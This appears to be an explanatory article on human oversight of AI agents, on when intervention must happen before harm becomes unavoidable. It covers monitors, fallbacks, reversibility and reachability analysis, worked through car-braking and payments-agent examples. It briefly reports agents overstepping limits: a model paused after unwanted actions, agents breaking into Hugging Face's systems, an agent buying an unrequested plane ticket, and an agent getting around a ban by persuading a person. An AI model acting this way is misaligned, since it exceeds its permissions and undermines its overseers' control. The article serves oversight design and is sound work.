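# Deciding when human overseers must intervene in an AI agent's actions before harm becomes unavoidable

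## What it takes to intervene in time

An AI agent is a program with tools that let it act, such as by running code, sending messages, moving money or steering a machine. Human oversight means that people watch the agent and can stop or redirect it. The *overseer* is the person or team with the authority and the means to stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing such oversight, covers whether overseers have the permissions, the skill and an accurate understanding of the situation, and whether any available intervention would deal with the risk at hand. An overseer can meet all these conditions and still act too late, because stopping the agent helps only up to a certain moment, which can pass well before any damage shows.

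Engineers first worked on this problem for aircraft and vehicles. American rules keep aircraft en route at least five miles apart. The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) uses this rule to explain that pilots must avoid both getting too close and any earlier situation from which even the best flying could still end in a collision. *Reachability as a Unifying Framework for Computing Helicopter Safe Operating Conditions* (2020) applies the idea to emergency landings and credits the standard way of computing those situations to work by Mitchell and colleagues in 2005. Learning systems then made human intervention harder. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) argued that these systems run so much faster than people that involving a person in each decision often defeats the purpose of using them. He instead suggested circuit breakers, which halt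 a system at a fixed limit as stock exchanges halt trading, and limits on behaviour that people adjust at their own slower pace.

Agents built on language models combine that speed with long unsupervised runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that may work for "hours, days, or even weeks". OpenAI paused internal access to one of them after it took unwanted actions, then restored access with a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, but its longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent can do a lot in 45 minutes without oversight, and monitoring does not always prevent harm.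 Warning signs had been visible inside OpenAI for weeks before its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, as Raftari (2026) recounts in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*.

### Three times and a braking car

Whether an intervention comes in time depends on three moments: the first detectable sign of danger, the *last safe moment*, and the harm itself. The last safe moment is the latest time at which starting the response still prevents the harm. The response time must be shorter than the interval from the first detectable sign to the last safe moment, not the longer interval from the sign to the harm.

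Suppose a driver first sees an obstacle 100 m straight ahead, and the car's brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. A car at speed *v* with deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) that is 40 m, so the driver can continue for another 60 m, or 3 seconds, and still avoid the crash by braking. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) the car needs 90 m, which leaves 10 m, or a third of a second.

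| | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to stop | 40 m | 90 m |
| Last safe moment, counted from first sight | 3 s | 0.33 s |
| Impact if nobody brakes | 5 s | 3.33 s |
| Result if the brakes bite after 2 s | Stops 20 m short | Hits at about 22 m/s |

A car going 50% faster has a third less time before impact but almost 90% less time before it must start braking to avoid a crash, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. For the last three seconds before impact, the faster car is undamaged and on open road but can no longer avoid a crash.

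In the car example, the state is the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, which here means the car has hit the obstacle. The *fallback* is the response carried out on intervention. For the car it is braking; for a software agent it might be pausing the program, revoking its access or rolling back its changes. The *safe set* contains the states from which the available fallback can still keep the system out of the failure set. At 20 m/s, these are the states at least 40 m from the obstacle. The *unrecoverable set* contains the states from which no available fallback can prevent failure. Control theorists call it the backward reachable tube of the failure set. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a car driving through a forest.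 The trees make up the failure set, and the tube also includes the positions and speeds from which the driver can no longer avoid them. Worse brakes make the tube bigger without changing the failure set.

Two functions quantify this. The *margin function* gives each state's distance from the failure set, and is negative inside it. For the car, it is the distance left to the obstacle. The *value function* gives the smallest margin that will occur if the best fallback starts now, which for the car is the distance left minus the stopping distance. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. One second after the driver, travelling at 30 m/s, first sees the obstacle, the margin is still 70 m but the value is −20 m.

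A *monitor* is a program that checks, while the agent runs, whether it is nearing the unrecoverable set. To give a person 2 seconds to respond, the monitor must raise the alarm when the distance falls to the stopping distance plus 2 seconds of travel, which is 80 m for the slower car and 150 m for the faster one. Since 150 m is 50 m further than anyone can see, no alarm setting will give the faster car's driver enough time. That car must go slower, sense further ahead, or brake without waiting for the driver. The last option is a *shield*, which blocks or replaces an action that would leave the safe set.

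The figure of 3 seconds also depends on what the car does in the meantime. *Time remaining* is the time from now to the last safe moment under a stated assumption about the agent's behaviour, which above was that the car held a steady speed. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s but gaining 2 m/s every second, the last safe moment comes just under 2 seconds after first sight, so the 2-second response is slightly too late. For this reason, control engineers usually assume the worst behaviour they consider possible when they calculate the time remaining.

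The last safe moment depends just as much on the fallback. TxDOT, the Texas transport department, designs roads for a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a gentler deceleration of 11.2 ft/s², or about 3.4 m/s². With those figures, the car at 20 m/s covers 50 m before the brakes come on and about 59 m afterwards, so 100 m is no longer enough. The reaction time is generous, since the Federal Highway Administration puts normal reaction times at about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds and notes that 2.5 exceeds the 90th percentile. Steering around the obstacle is another fallback, with its own deadline. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses a "time-to-evade" to trigger the manoeuvre. When several fallbacks exist, the last safe moment is the latest time at which at least one of them still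 works.

A fallback also has to end somewhere safe. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) describes a design for automated cars that computes a "last safe intervention time", at which the car must switch to an emergency path. It notes that a simple emergency stop is a poor choice on a motorway, because a car stopped in the fast lane is still in danger.

### Where the response time goes

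*Response time* runs from the first detectable sign of danger until the fallback takes effect. It has seven parts: detecting, notifying, attending, understanding, deciding, acting and taking effect. For example, an agent clearing old files from a company's servers might start on the wrong folder. A monitor has to detect the mistake and send an alert to a person, who may be in a meeting and must turn their attention to the alert. That person then has to read enough of the agent's record to understand what it is doing, decide whether to pause it, and give the command. The command has to reach the running program, which may still finish the deletion it has begun.

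National Academies' *Key Components of Sight Distance* divides a driver's reaction into perceiving the hazard, working out what it means and what to do, and starting the manoeuvre. A driver is already looking at the road, but an overseer with other work to do must first be notified and turn their attention to the problem. Road designers count the time the manoeuvre itself takes separately from reaction time, and we should do the same here. The calculation of the last safe moment already includes the 40 m of braking, so adding it to the response time would count it twice.

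A chemical plant operator's position is closer to the overseer's, because the operator supervises a process that mostly runs itself. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts an alarm as protection against a major accident only if the whole chain is in place: the sensor, the device that announces the alarm, the operator's response, and the equipment the operator uses to act on the process. An alarm doesn't count, for example, if the valve the operator would need to close doesn't work.

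The process industries call the time available the process safety time, but their definitions differ on when it ends. The international standard IEC 61508, as quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, ends it when the action must be complete to prevent the hazardous event. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, ends it at the event itself in *Process Safety Time*. IEC 61511, the process industry's own standard, does the same, but Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511* notes the standard's caution that the safety system must finish early enough to allow for lag, such as the time a vessel takes to cool. Someone who overlooks this caution and counts to the impact would give the car at 20 m/s 5 seconds and conclude that a 4-second response is fast enough, but the car would still hit the obstacle.

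Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, studied a distillation column in a planned chemical plant. They required the operator's time to "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act" to be less than the process safety time. They estimated the process safety time by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's design limit by the rate of change, then checked the answer in a simulation. In one scenario they shut off a condenser's coolant, and the temperature at a compressor outlet rose from its alarm setting of 80 °C towards a limit of 120 °C. In others, pressure rose in the column or liquid drained from its base. Every scenario left well under the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends as the minimum for an operator's response to a safety alarm, so they concluded that an alarm and an operator could not count as effective protection there.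 That minimum is a cautious design rule, and a good operator might well be quicker. Still, the right time to find such a problem is before the plant is built, as the engineers did here.

### Before, during and after

An overseer can approve each action beforehand, supervise while the agent runs, or review its actions afterwards. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call these ex-ante, in-flight and ex-post supervision, with the human in, on or after the loop respectively. They reserve "control" for measures that prevent failures. In their account, much of what people call oversight only detects failures, repairs them or gives someone a reason to avoid the next one. When oversight does prevent a failure, it does so by triggering a control.

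Requiring a person's approval before an agent acts can prevent harm, and it removes most of the time pressure because the agent waits. This works only where waiting is safe, as it is for a coding agent left idle overnight but not for a car moving at 30 m/s. The person also has to understand the request. Manheim and Homewood warn that someone whose job is to approve a predetermined decision supplies only a "veneer of human oversight".

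Approving each action is also tedious, and people gradually stop doing it. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching the agent, which seems fair, but it doesn't show that watching works. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the figures don't measure how often anyone stepped in before it was too late to prevent harm.

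Supervising an agent while it runs prevents harm only if the overseer can intervene in time, which isn't possible with some systems. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injection, which happens too fast for a person to intervene. A language model's changes to a complex codebase pose a different problem, since even the system's developers often can't tell what a change will do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may not work against agents that take consequential and irreversible actions.

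Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is too late to prevent most harms and can only help prevent them from happening again. The exception is harm that lags behind the action causing it, because overseers may still have time to intervene. For example, a bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer if it spots the transfer soon enough.

An *irreversible action*, one whose effects no available response can undo, has no such lag, so the last safe moment to intervene is just before the action. If the agent acts first and asks second, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore calls for confirmation before high-impact actions. It also suggests holding back only the steps that depend on the unconfirmed action, so that the agent can continue with the rest and nobody is tempted to drop the check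 to save time.

Such actions look rare. Anthropic classed 0.8% of the tool calls it studied as apparently irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. A typical example was sending an email to a customer. Claude itself classified the calls, judging each one in isolation. But an agent can also get past the point of recovery through a series of steps that are each easy to undo, which this method would not detect.

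## Defining the harm and the response that can still prevent it

Working out the last safe moment to intervene requires first writing down the failure set and the fallback. Both were obvious in the braking car example but rarely are for a software agent.

Take an agent that pays a company's suppliers. It submits payments of $10,000 each during the day, and the bank sends them all at 17:00. The account starts the day with $100,000, and the company needs to keep at least $40,000 in it to cover wages.

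### Stating failure as an outcome

If the company defines failure as a list of forbidden words or commands, it will miss some harms and block harmless work. For example, if it bans the delete command, the agent can still destroy a file by overwriting it but can no longer delete its own temporary files. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) warns that even a database query beginning with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, isn't necessarily read-only, because it can call functions that do other things. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues) points out that an agent can also get around a ban by emailing a person and persuading them to do the forbidden thing.

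The alternative is to define failure by what happens in the world. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above their monthly cost of living. For the payments agent, failure is a balance below $40,000, however the money left the account. The margin function is then the balance minus $40,000, which is $60,000 in the morning.

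Some failures have no natural numerical measure, for example a customer record leaving the company's network. A function that gives +1 while every record is inside and −1 once one is outside would be correct but give no warning. A more useful margin counts the barriers that remain. It might be 3 while the agent has no access to the records, 2 once it has access, 1 once it has copied a record into a draft email, and −1 once it has sent the email. These numbers only rank situations by danger. They don't measure the time left, since moving from 2 to 1 may take a month or a second.

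An agent can also fail in several ways, and the smallest safety margin can serve as a single measure for all of them. In a simulated driving test, Pandya and colleagues used the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The same rule works for failures involving money and records, even though they have no common unit, because the smallest margin is negative exactly when at least one failure has happened. The choice of units affects only how early a warning comes.

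The definition must also state when the outcome counts. In another of Pandya and colleagues' tests, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. An over-budget cart did no harm until checkout, when the agent could no longer change it. Suppose the cart holds two items at $30, one at $20 and three at $5, for a total of $95, and the agent has two removals left. Removing both $30 items brings the total to $35. Removing a $5 item first brings the total closer to the budget but makes failure unavoidable, because the lowest total the agent can then reach is $60.

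Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, made this kind of mistake in the test and succeeded with five of the eight starting carts. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded with seven, as did an even smaller model that Pandya and colleagues had trained on the outcomes of its actions. Eight carts are too few to rank the models, but the mistake is easy to make because each removal looks like progress.

An outcome-based definition covers every route to the harm, including routes nobody foresaw. It doesn't cover a harm that nobody thought to write down.

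### Choosing the fallback

An overseer has roughly six kinds of fallback, and a company can combine them.

| Fallback | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends the agent's run | Half-finished work is itself harmful |
| Hold | Pauses the agent and keeps its place | The situation gets worse while the agent waits |
| Hand over | Gives control to a person or backup system | The person or backup isn't ready |
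| Reduce permissions | Removes some of the agent's access | The harm is already under way, or needs only the access that remains |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier state | The effects have spread beyond the saved state |
| Compensate | Takes a new action to offset the harm | Nothing can offset it, or the cost is too high |

The choice of fallback can move the last safe moment by hours. Suppose the payments agent starts paying invoices twice, and by noon it has submitted eight payments. The balance is still $100,000, so the margin is still $60,000. If the company can only stop the agent, all eight payments will go out at 17:00 and leave $20,000 in the account. The value function is already −$20,000, and the last safe moment came just before the agent submitted the seventh payment.

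Now suppose staff can also cancel payments that the bank hasn't yet sent, and that cancelling takes ten minutes. They then have until 16:50 to start. The agent and the harm are the same as before, but the safe set now includes situations throughout the afternoon from which the company previously couldn't recover. Adding a fallback never shrinks the safe set, because the old fallbacks are still available. But it enlarges the set only if it is ready to use, which a cancellation service isn't if nobody on duty has the password.

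Stopping an agent is the most familiar fallback, but it can do harm. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that someone shuts down after it has sent two of the five invitations to a business meeting, leaving two people expecting a meeting that may not happen. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare for this before it starts, for example by launching a script that will tell the invitees if the agent stops. They also distinguish shutting an agent down from revoking particular access, such as its financial credentials. Without those credentials, the payments agent could still match invoices to orders but could not pay anyone.

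For a moving vehicle, doing nothing can cause a crash. Pandya and colleagues tested this in a driving simulation using LlamaGuard, a safety classifier for language models, which they retrained for driving. Its only response to danger was to stop. It had the lowest failure rate of the safeguards they compared, but only because the simulation then ended before the car could crash. A real car doesn't have that option. The car reached its goal no more often than without a safeguard.

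Even when the same classifier was given a recovery policy that could steer away from danger, the success rate didn't improve much. The classifier had learned to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often raised the alarm too late for steering to help. A monitor designed for one fallback may therefore raise the alarm too late for a different fallback to work.

Williams and Yampolskiy note in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) that people who rely on automation become less able to take over from it. A clerk who hasn't processed a payment by hand for a year may need much longer than ten minutes to find and cancel the right payments.

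Published work on agents covers monitoring far more often than recovery from their mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only 2 clearly described recovery. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in just 27 of 435 works. Companies may have unpublished fallbacks, but anyone deploying an agent can't assume it comes with one.

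### Which actions someone can undo

Whether rolling back or compensating will work depends on what the agent has done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, set aside actions that only read information and sort the rest into three classes. A reversible action, such as creating a file, has an exact inverse, in this case deleting the file. A compensable action, such as buying a ticket, has no exact inverse, but a further action, such as cancelling the ticket for a fee, can make the result acceptable. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of some data, can be neither undone nor compensated for. The classes resemble the saga pattern, a 1987 method for long database transactions in which each step has a compensating step to run if a later one fails.

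For timing, it helps to add a category of pausable actions, which the agent has started but which haven't yet taken effect. A payment scheduled for 17:00 is pausable until then. After that it may be compensable, if the supplier is honest and returns the money, or irreversible, if the supplier is a fraudster who has emptied the account. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that, when asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices only when it is too late for a refund. The purchase was compensable until the refund period ended, so that was the last safe moment to intervene.

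Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the practical advice is sound. Making an agent more capable won't let it unsend an email, so developers should instead improve the tools, adding ways to cancel actions and leaving irreversible steps until late in a task.

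Researchers disagree about how to classify that email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. The non-profit Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) lists sending communications as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in the most severe of their five classes, even if the sender can delete the message. It makes little sense to classify an action without saying which failure it might lead to. A correction fixes an email with the wrong meeting time if it arrives before the meeting, but it can't make the recipient forget a leaked list of salaries.

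This is also why undoing a command may not undo its consequences. In the classical theory of planning, as *POLAR* (2026) summarises it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. That works when the model of the state includes everything that matters. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration in practice:

- someone recorded the earlier state in full
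- whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without another person's help
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Even when all three hold, restoring the old state can do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and someone else change it afterward. Restoring the saved copy returned the file to its original contents but erased the later change. Merging the two versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row someone had since added to it, though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. So the chance to undo an agent's action safely can end when a colleague starts building on the agent's work.

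An undo button that hides which effects it can't reverse is dangerous, because people may let an agent continue believing they can reverse everything later. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface for agents that operate ordinary applications. Before a rollback, the interface shows which steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't automatically compensate for.

Classifying actions in advance is hard. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry rates 536 tools that agents can use and puts 21.5% of them in the most severe class. That is far above Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions, but Anthropic counted uses rather than tools, and agents use some tools much more than others. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Part of the disagreement was over whether outsiders seeing a change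 should affect its rating. The registry treats any unrecognised tool as irreversible, which is a sensible default because the people who defined the classes applied them inconsistently.

### Learning to recognise irreversible states

A robot that learns by trial and error may push an object off a table and then be unable to reach it, so someone has to keep watching and put the object back. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tried to have agents learn for themselves which states they couldn't recover from, so that they would call for a person only when they needed one. They defined a state as irreversible if the agent couldn't get back from it to its normal starting conditions. A person could still pick the object up, so the robot could recover from such a state with help, but not alone.

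In one study, an agent trained a classifier to estimate whether its current state was reversible, and asked for help when the estimate fell below 0.5. A person then reset the scene and labelled the states the agent had visited since the last reset. Checking every state would have taken far too long, but every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person could find the first one by checking the midpoint of the record, discarding half and repeating. This takes about 17 checks for 100,000 states. The training also penalised actions that led to irreversible states, so the agent learned to avoid them.

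Xie and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In a maze with trenches the agent couldn't climb out of, the method needed an average of 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. It needed 80 resets in a task that involved moving a mug and 124 in one that involved inserting a peg, and the researchers reported up to 15 times fewer interventions in these two tasks than earlier methods required. The fourth task, which used a running figure that could flip onto its back, required around 750 resets.

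In the maze, the classifier also marked safe areas away from the goal as irreversible. These labels helped training by keeping the agent on its route, but they would cause false alarms for an overseer. Xie and colleagues also warn that if an agent first encounters irreversible states late in training, the classifier may mistake them for safe ones and delay the call for help.

The bigger limitation for preventing harm is that the agent asks for help only once it estimates that it is already stuck. A person can still pick up a mug from the floor at that point, but it would be too late to recover money sent to a fraudster. After an incident, an expert could still use the labelling method's binary search to find the last safe moment in a long record of an agent's actions.

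### Screening an agent without a mathematical model

Most companies have no simulator or equations for their agents, but they can still judge roughly how likely an overseer is to intervene in time. Williams and Yampolskiy use four indicators. Time delay is how long the system's output takes to have a significant effect, estimated to the nearest order of magnitude. Observability runs from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for a system whose relevant workings anyone can easily understand. Human attention is how much time operators spend checking the system when nothing seems wrong, or how long they leave between checks. Correctability also runs from 0 to 5, and is high if operators can switch the system off without disruption or if a backup can quickly take over.

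Partnership on AI uses three factors to decide how robust an agent's failure detection should be: stakes (how serious a failure could be), reversibility (how easily someone can correct it), and affordances (what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions).

Suppose a clerk reviews the payments agent's work at 10:00 and 16:00, and the agent uses a fixed set of tools. The two methods might then give these results, in which the scores are illustrative.

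| Method | Factor | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and Yampolskiy | Time delay | Hours |
| | Observability | 3: the payments are visible, but the reasons for them are less clear |
| | Human attention | Two short checks a day |
| | Correctability | 4 before 17:00, 1 afterwards |
| Partnership on AI | Stakes | High, because it handles money and financial data |
| | Reversibility | Irreversible, or conditionally reversible until 17:00 |
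| | Affordances | Constrained |

A few minutes' work with either method shows that the agent needs close monitoring before 17:00. But a payment that the bank can cancel until 17:00 could be classed as either reversible or irreversible, because Partnership on AI lists financial transactions as irreversible and actions through outside services with "conditional reversibility" as reversible.

The company also can't tell from the scores whether the clerk will be in time. If the agent submits a wrong payment at 15:30, the clerk can find it at 16:00 and has 50 minutes to start cancelling it. If the agent submits the same payment at 16:15, nobody will look at it before the bank sends it. The time delay is "hours" or close to it in both cases, and all the other scores are identical. The company can find this gap only by working back from 17:00, and could close it by barring the agent from submitting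 payments after the clerk's last check.

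## Computing the last safe moment by reachability analysis

The company with the payments agent could find its last safe moment by working back from 17:00. Reachability analysis does this for every state a system can be in. It needs a model of the system, meaning rules or equations that give the next state for each action. With a good model of a small system, the answer is exact, apart from rounding.

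*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives an example of a mistake that reachability analysis can catch. A self-driving car speeds up as it approaches a traffic jam, which does no immediate harm but leaves the car too little room to stop.

### The value function and its recursion

The value function gives the smallest margin that will occur if the best fallback starts now. In symbols:

*V*(*s*) = max over *π* of [ min over *t* ≥ 0 of ℓ(*s*ₜ) ]

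Here *s* is the current state, *s*ₜ is the state *t* steps later, ℓ is the margin function, and *π* is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state. The inner minimum is the margin at the moment when the system comes closest to failure under a given policy. The outer maximum is the largest such margin that any policy achieves. If it is negative, every policy leads to failure.

The zero level of *V* is therefore the boundary between the safe set, where *V* is zero or more, and the unrecoverable set, where it is negative. The last safe moment is the last instant before the system crosses that boundary. (Some papers count a value of exactly zero as unsafe, which makes little practical difference.)

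The maximum should cover only the policies available to the overseer. Pandya and colleagues include everything the AI system could do to avoid failure, but an overseer whose only command is "stop" has far fewer options.

Trying every policy from every state would take far too long, but a recursion avoids this:

*V*(*s*) = min{ ℓ(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*s*′) }

Here *a* is an action and *s*′ is the state it leads to. The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the current margin and the smallest later margin, and the later one depends only on the next state. Backward induction can therefore calculate the value by starting at the end, where no decisions remain and the value equals the margin, and moving back one step at a time.

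Pandya and colleagues use a slightly different recursion, which starts with the next state's margin and averages over the possible results when an action's effect is uncertain. Averaging can hide a risk of unavoidable failure. If an action has a 90% chance of leading to a value of 10 and a 10% chance of leading to −20, the average is 7, which looks safe despite the 10% chance that failure becomes unavoidable.

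### Working backward through a shopping cart

One of the shopping-cart runs that Pandya and colleagues published is small enough to solve by hand. The agent, Llama-3.1-8B, started with seven items costing $469.89 in total and had the usual limits of a $50 budget and five removals.

Unlike a car crash, which counts whenever it happens, the cart's total counts only at checkout. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* distinguishes a backward reachable *set*, which concerns failure at exactly the final time, from a backward reachable *tube*, which concerns failure at any time up to then. We need the tube for the car but only the set for the cart, so we can drop the current margin from the cart's recursion. A cart's value at checkout is $50 minus its total. Before checkout, it is the best value the agent can get by removing one more item.

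The seven items cost $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. Even the three cheapest come to $55.41, so the agent must use all five removals and finish with two items. Of the 21 possible pairs, only four cost $50 or less:

- $14.47 and $16.99
- $14.47 and $23.95
- $14.47 and $34.00
- $16.99 and $23.95.

One step before checkout, the agent has three items in its cart and one removal left. The cart is safe if it contains one of the four affordable pairs, because the agent can remove the other item. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so a cart is safe as long as it contains an affordable pair.

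| Removals left | Possible carts | Safe carts | Item the agent had just removed | Lowest total it could still reach | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | None | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | $68.50 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| 3 | 21 | 19 | $23.95 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| 2 | 35 | 25 | $14.47 | $50.99 | −$0.99 |
| 1 | 35 | 16 | $34.00 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |
| 0 | 21 | 4 | $209.99 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |

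The prices and the order of removals come from the published run, and the rest of the table is arithmetic derived from them.

After two removals, the cart still contained two affordable pairs, and both included the $14.47 item. The agent then removed that item. The cheapest remaining pair cost $50.99, which was 99 cents over budget, so failure was unavoidable with two moves still to go. Removing any of the other four items would have left at least one affordable pair.

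Removing the $14.47 item isn't always a mistake. The guardrail that Pandya and colleagues trained removed it first and still finished at $40.94, because the $23.95 item was still there to pair with the $16.99 one.

The value stayed at $18.54 and then turned negative in a single move. A monitor that relies on a gradual decline would miss this, so when an agent acts in steps, the monitor must also check where the next action could lead.

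### Continuous motion and worst-case disturbances

A car doesn't move in steps. As the steps in the recursion become shorter and shorter, it turns into a differential equation named after Hamilton and Jacobi. Isaacs' name is added when something works against the controller. Qadri and colleagues give it in this form, with ℓ here replacing their symbol for the margin:

min{ ℓ(*s*) − *V*(*s*, *t*), ∂*V*/∂*t* + max over *a* of min over *d* of ∇*V* · *f*(*s*, *a*, *d*, *t*) } = 0

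with *V*(*s*, 0) = ℓ(*s*). Time runs from a negative number, at the start of the period under study, up to 0 at its end.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | State | Distance to the obstacle, and speed |
| ℓ(*s*) | Margin now | Distance to the obstacle |
| *V*(*s*, *t*) | Smallest margin between time *t* and the end, under the best fallback | Distance left after stopping, if the period is long enough |
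| *a* | Control, which the fallback chooses | Anything from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s² |
| *d* | Disturbance, which the fallback doesn't choose | Loss of grip |
| *f* | Dynamics: how fast each part of the state changes | Distance shrinks at the car's speed, and speed changes with the brakes or accelerator |
| ∂*V*/∂*t* | Change in value as *t* moves forward with the state fixed | Zero, if the period is long enough for the car to stop |
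| ∇*V* | Change in value for a small change in each part of the state | At 20 m/s, +1 m per extra metre of distance and −4 m per extra m/s of speed |

The product ∇*V* · *f* is the rate at which the value changes as the car moves. At 20 m/s on a dry road, a car that holds its speed loses 20 m of value every second, because it gets 20 m closer to the obstacle. Each 1 m/s of added speed lowers the value by a further 4 m, so a car accelerating at 2 m/s² loses another 2 × 4 = 8 m, or 28 m a second. A car braking at 5 m/s² loses 20 m and regains 5 × 4 = 20 m, so its value stays the same.

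Since the smaller of the two quantities is zero, neither can be negative and at least one must be zero. The first is the current margin minus the value, so the value can never exceed the margin. The second is the rate of change of the value when the fallback does its best against the worst disturbance. As with the braking car, this rate is zero until the closest approach to the obstacle. Solving the equation therefore gives both the deadline and the best response, which in each state is the control that maximizes ∇*V* · *f*.

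The analysis has to cover a long enough period. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s and is 30 m from the obstacle. Even with full braking, it will crash in 2 seconds, but an analysis covering only the next second would classify its state as safe.

The disturbance is everything the fallback doesn't control, such as wind, friction or another driver. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* treats it as an opponent that sees each control as the fallback chooses it and can respond instantly. Wind doesn't respond to controls, but it could happen to blow in the way that is worst for the chosen control, and a guarantee has to cover that case.

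For example, suppose the road might be wet, so that full braking could produce a deceleration anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s². In the worst case, the car needs 50 m rather than 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the last safe moment comes half a second earlier. In the cart example, if one click might fail and use up a removal, even the starting cart is unsafe in the worst case, because the agent would finish with at least three items and a total of $55.41 or more.

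### Possible failure and unavoidable failure

The states from which a car could crash are very different from the states from which it can't avoid crashing, but researchers use similar names for the two sets. The table compares them over the next 10 seconds for a car travelling at 20 m/s on a road that might be wet.

| Question | Yes if the obstacle is closer than |
|---|---|
| Could the car hit the obstacle if it did the worst thing possible? | 300 m |
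| Will the car hit it if it holds its speed? | 200 m |
| Could the car hit it despite full braking from now on? | 50 m |
| Will the car hit it despite full braking, even on a dry road? | 40 m |

*Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) distinguishes two reachable sets. The *maximal* set contains the states from which some control leads to the target, and the *minimal* set contains those from which every control leads there. With a crash as the target, the 300 m figure belongs to the maximal set, which is too broad to help decide when to intervene because a car approaching any obstacle could accelerate into it.

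The 200 m figure is a forecast based on what the agent is expected to do. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) relies on the same kind of forecast when it uses the term "backward reachable tube" for the set of states from which a controller following its own fixed policy reaches failure. Computing this set is a good way to find a controller's faults, but someone who intervenes can still prevent failure from most of these states.

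The deadline for intervening is 50 m. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the tube in the usual way, as the states from which the system will enter the failure set under some worst-case disturbance, whatever the controls do. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (Wang, Leung and Pavone, 2020) calls these regions of "possible inevitable collision". The word "possible" is accurate because between 40 and 50 m the car crashes if the road is wet but stops in time if it is dry. An overseer who has missed the 50 m deadline should therefore still brake.

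A worst-case analysis must also limit what it assumes other agents might do. Wang and colleagues show a car surrounded by others on a motorway, where a collision is inevitable if all the other drivers try to cause one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give a similar example and remark that a car forbidden to enter such situations would have to stay in the parking lot. They suggest assuming that other drivers behave within reasonable limits, for example that the car in front brakes no harder than some maximum rate, and they want regulators to help set those limits.

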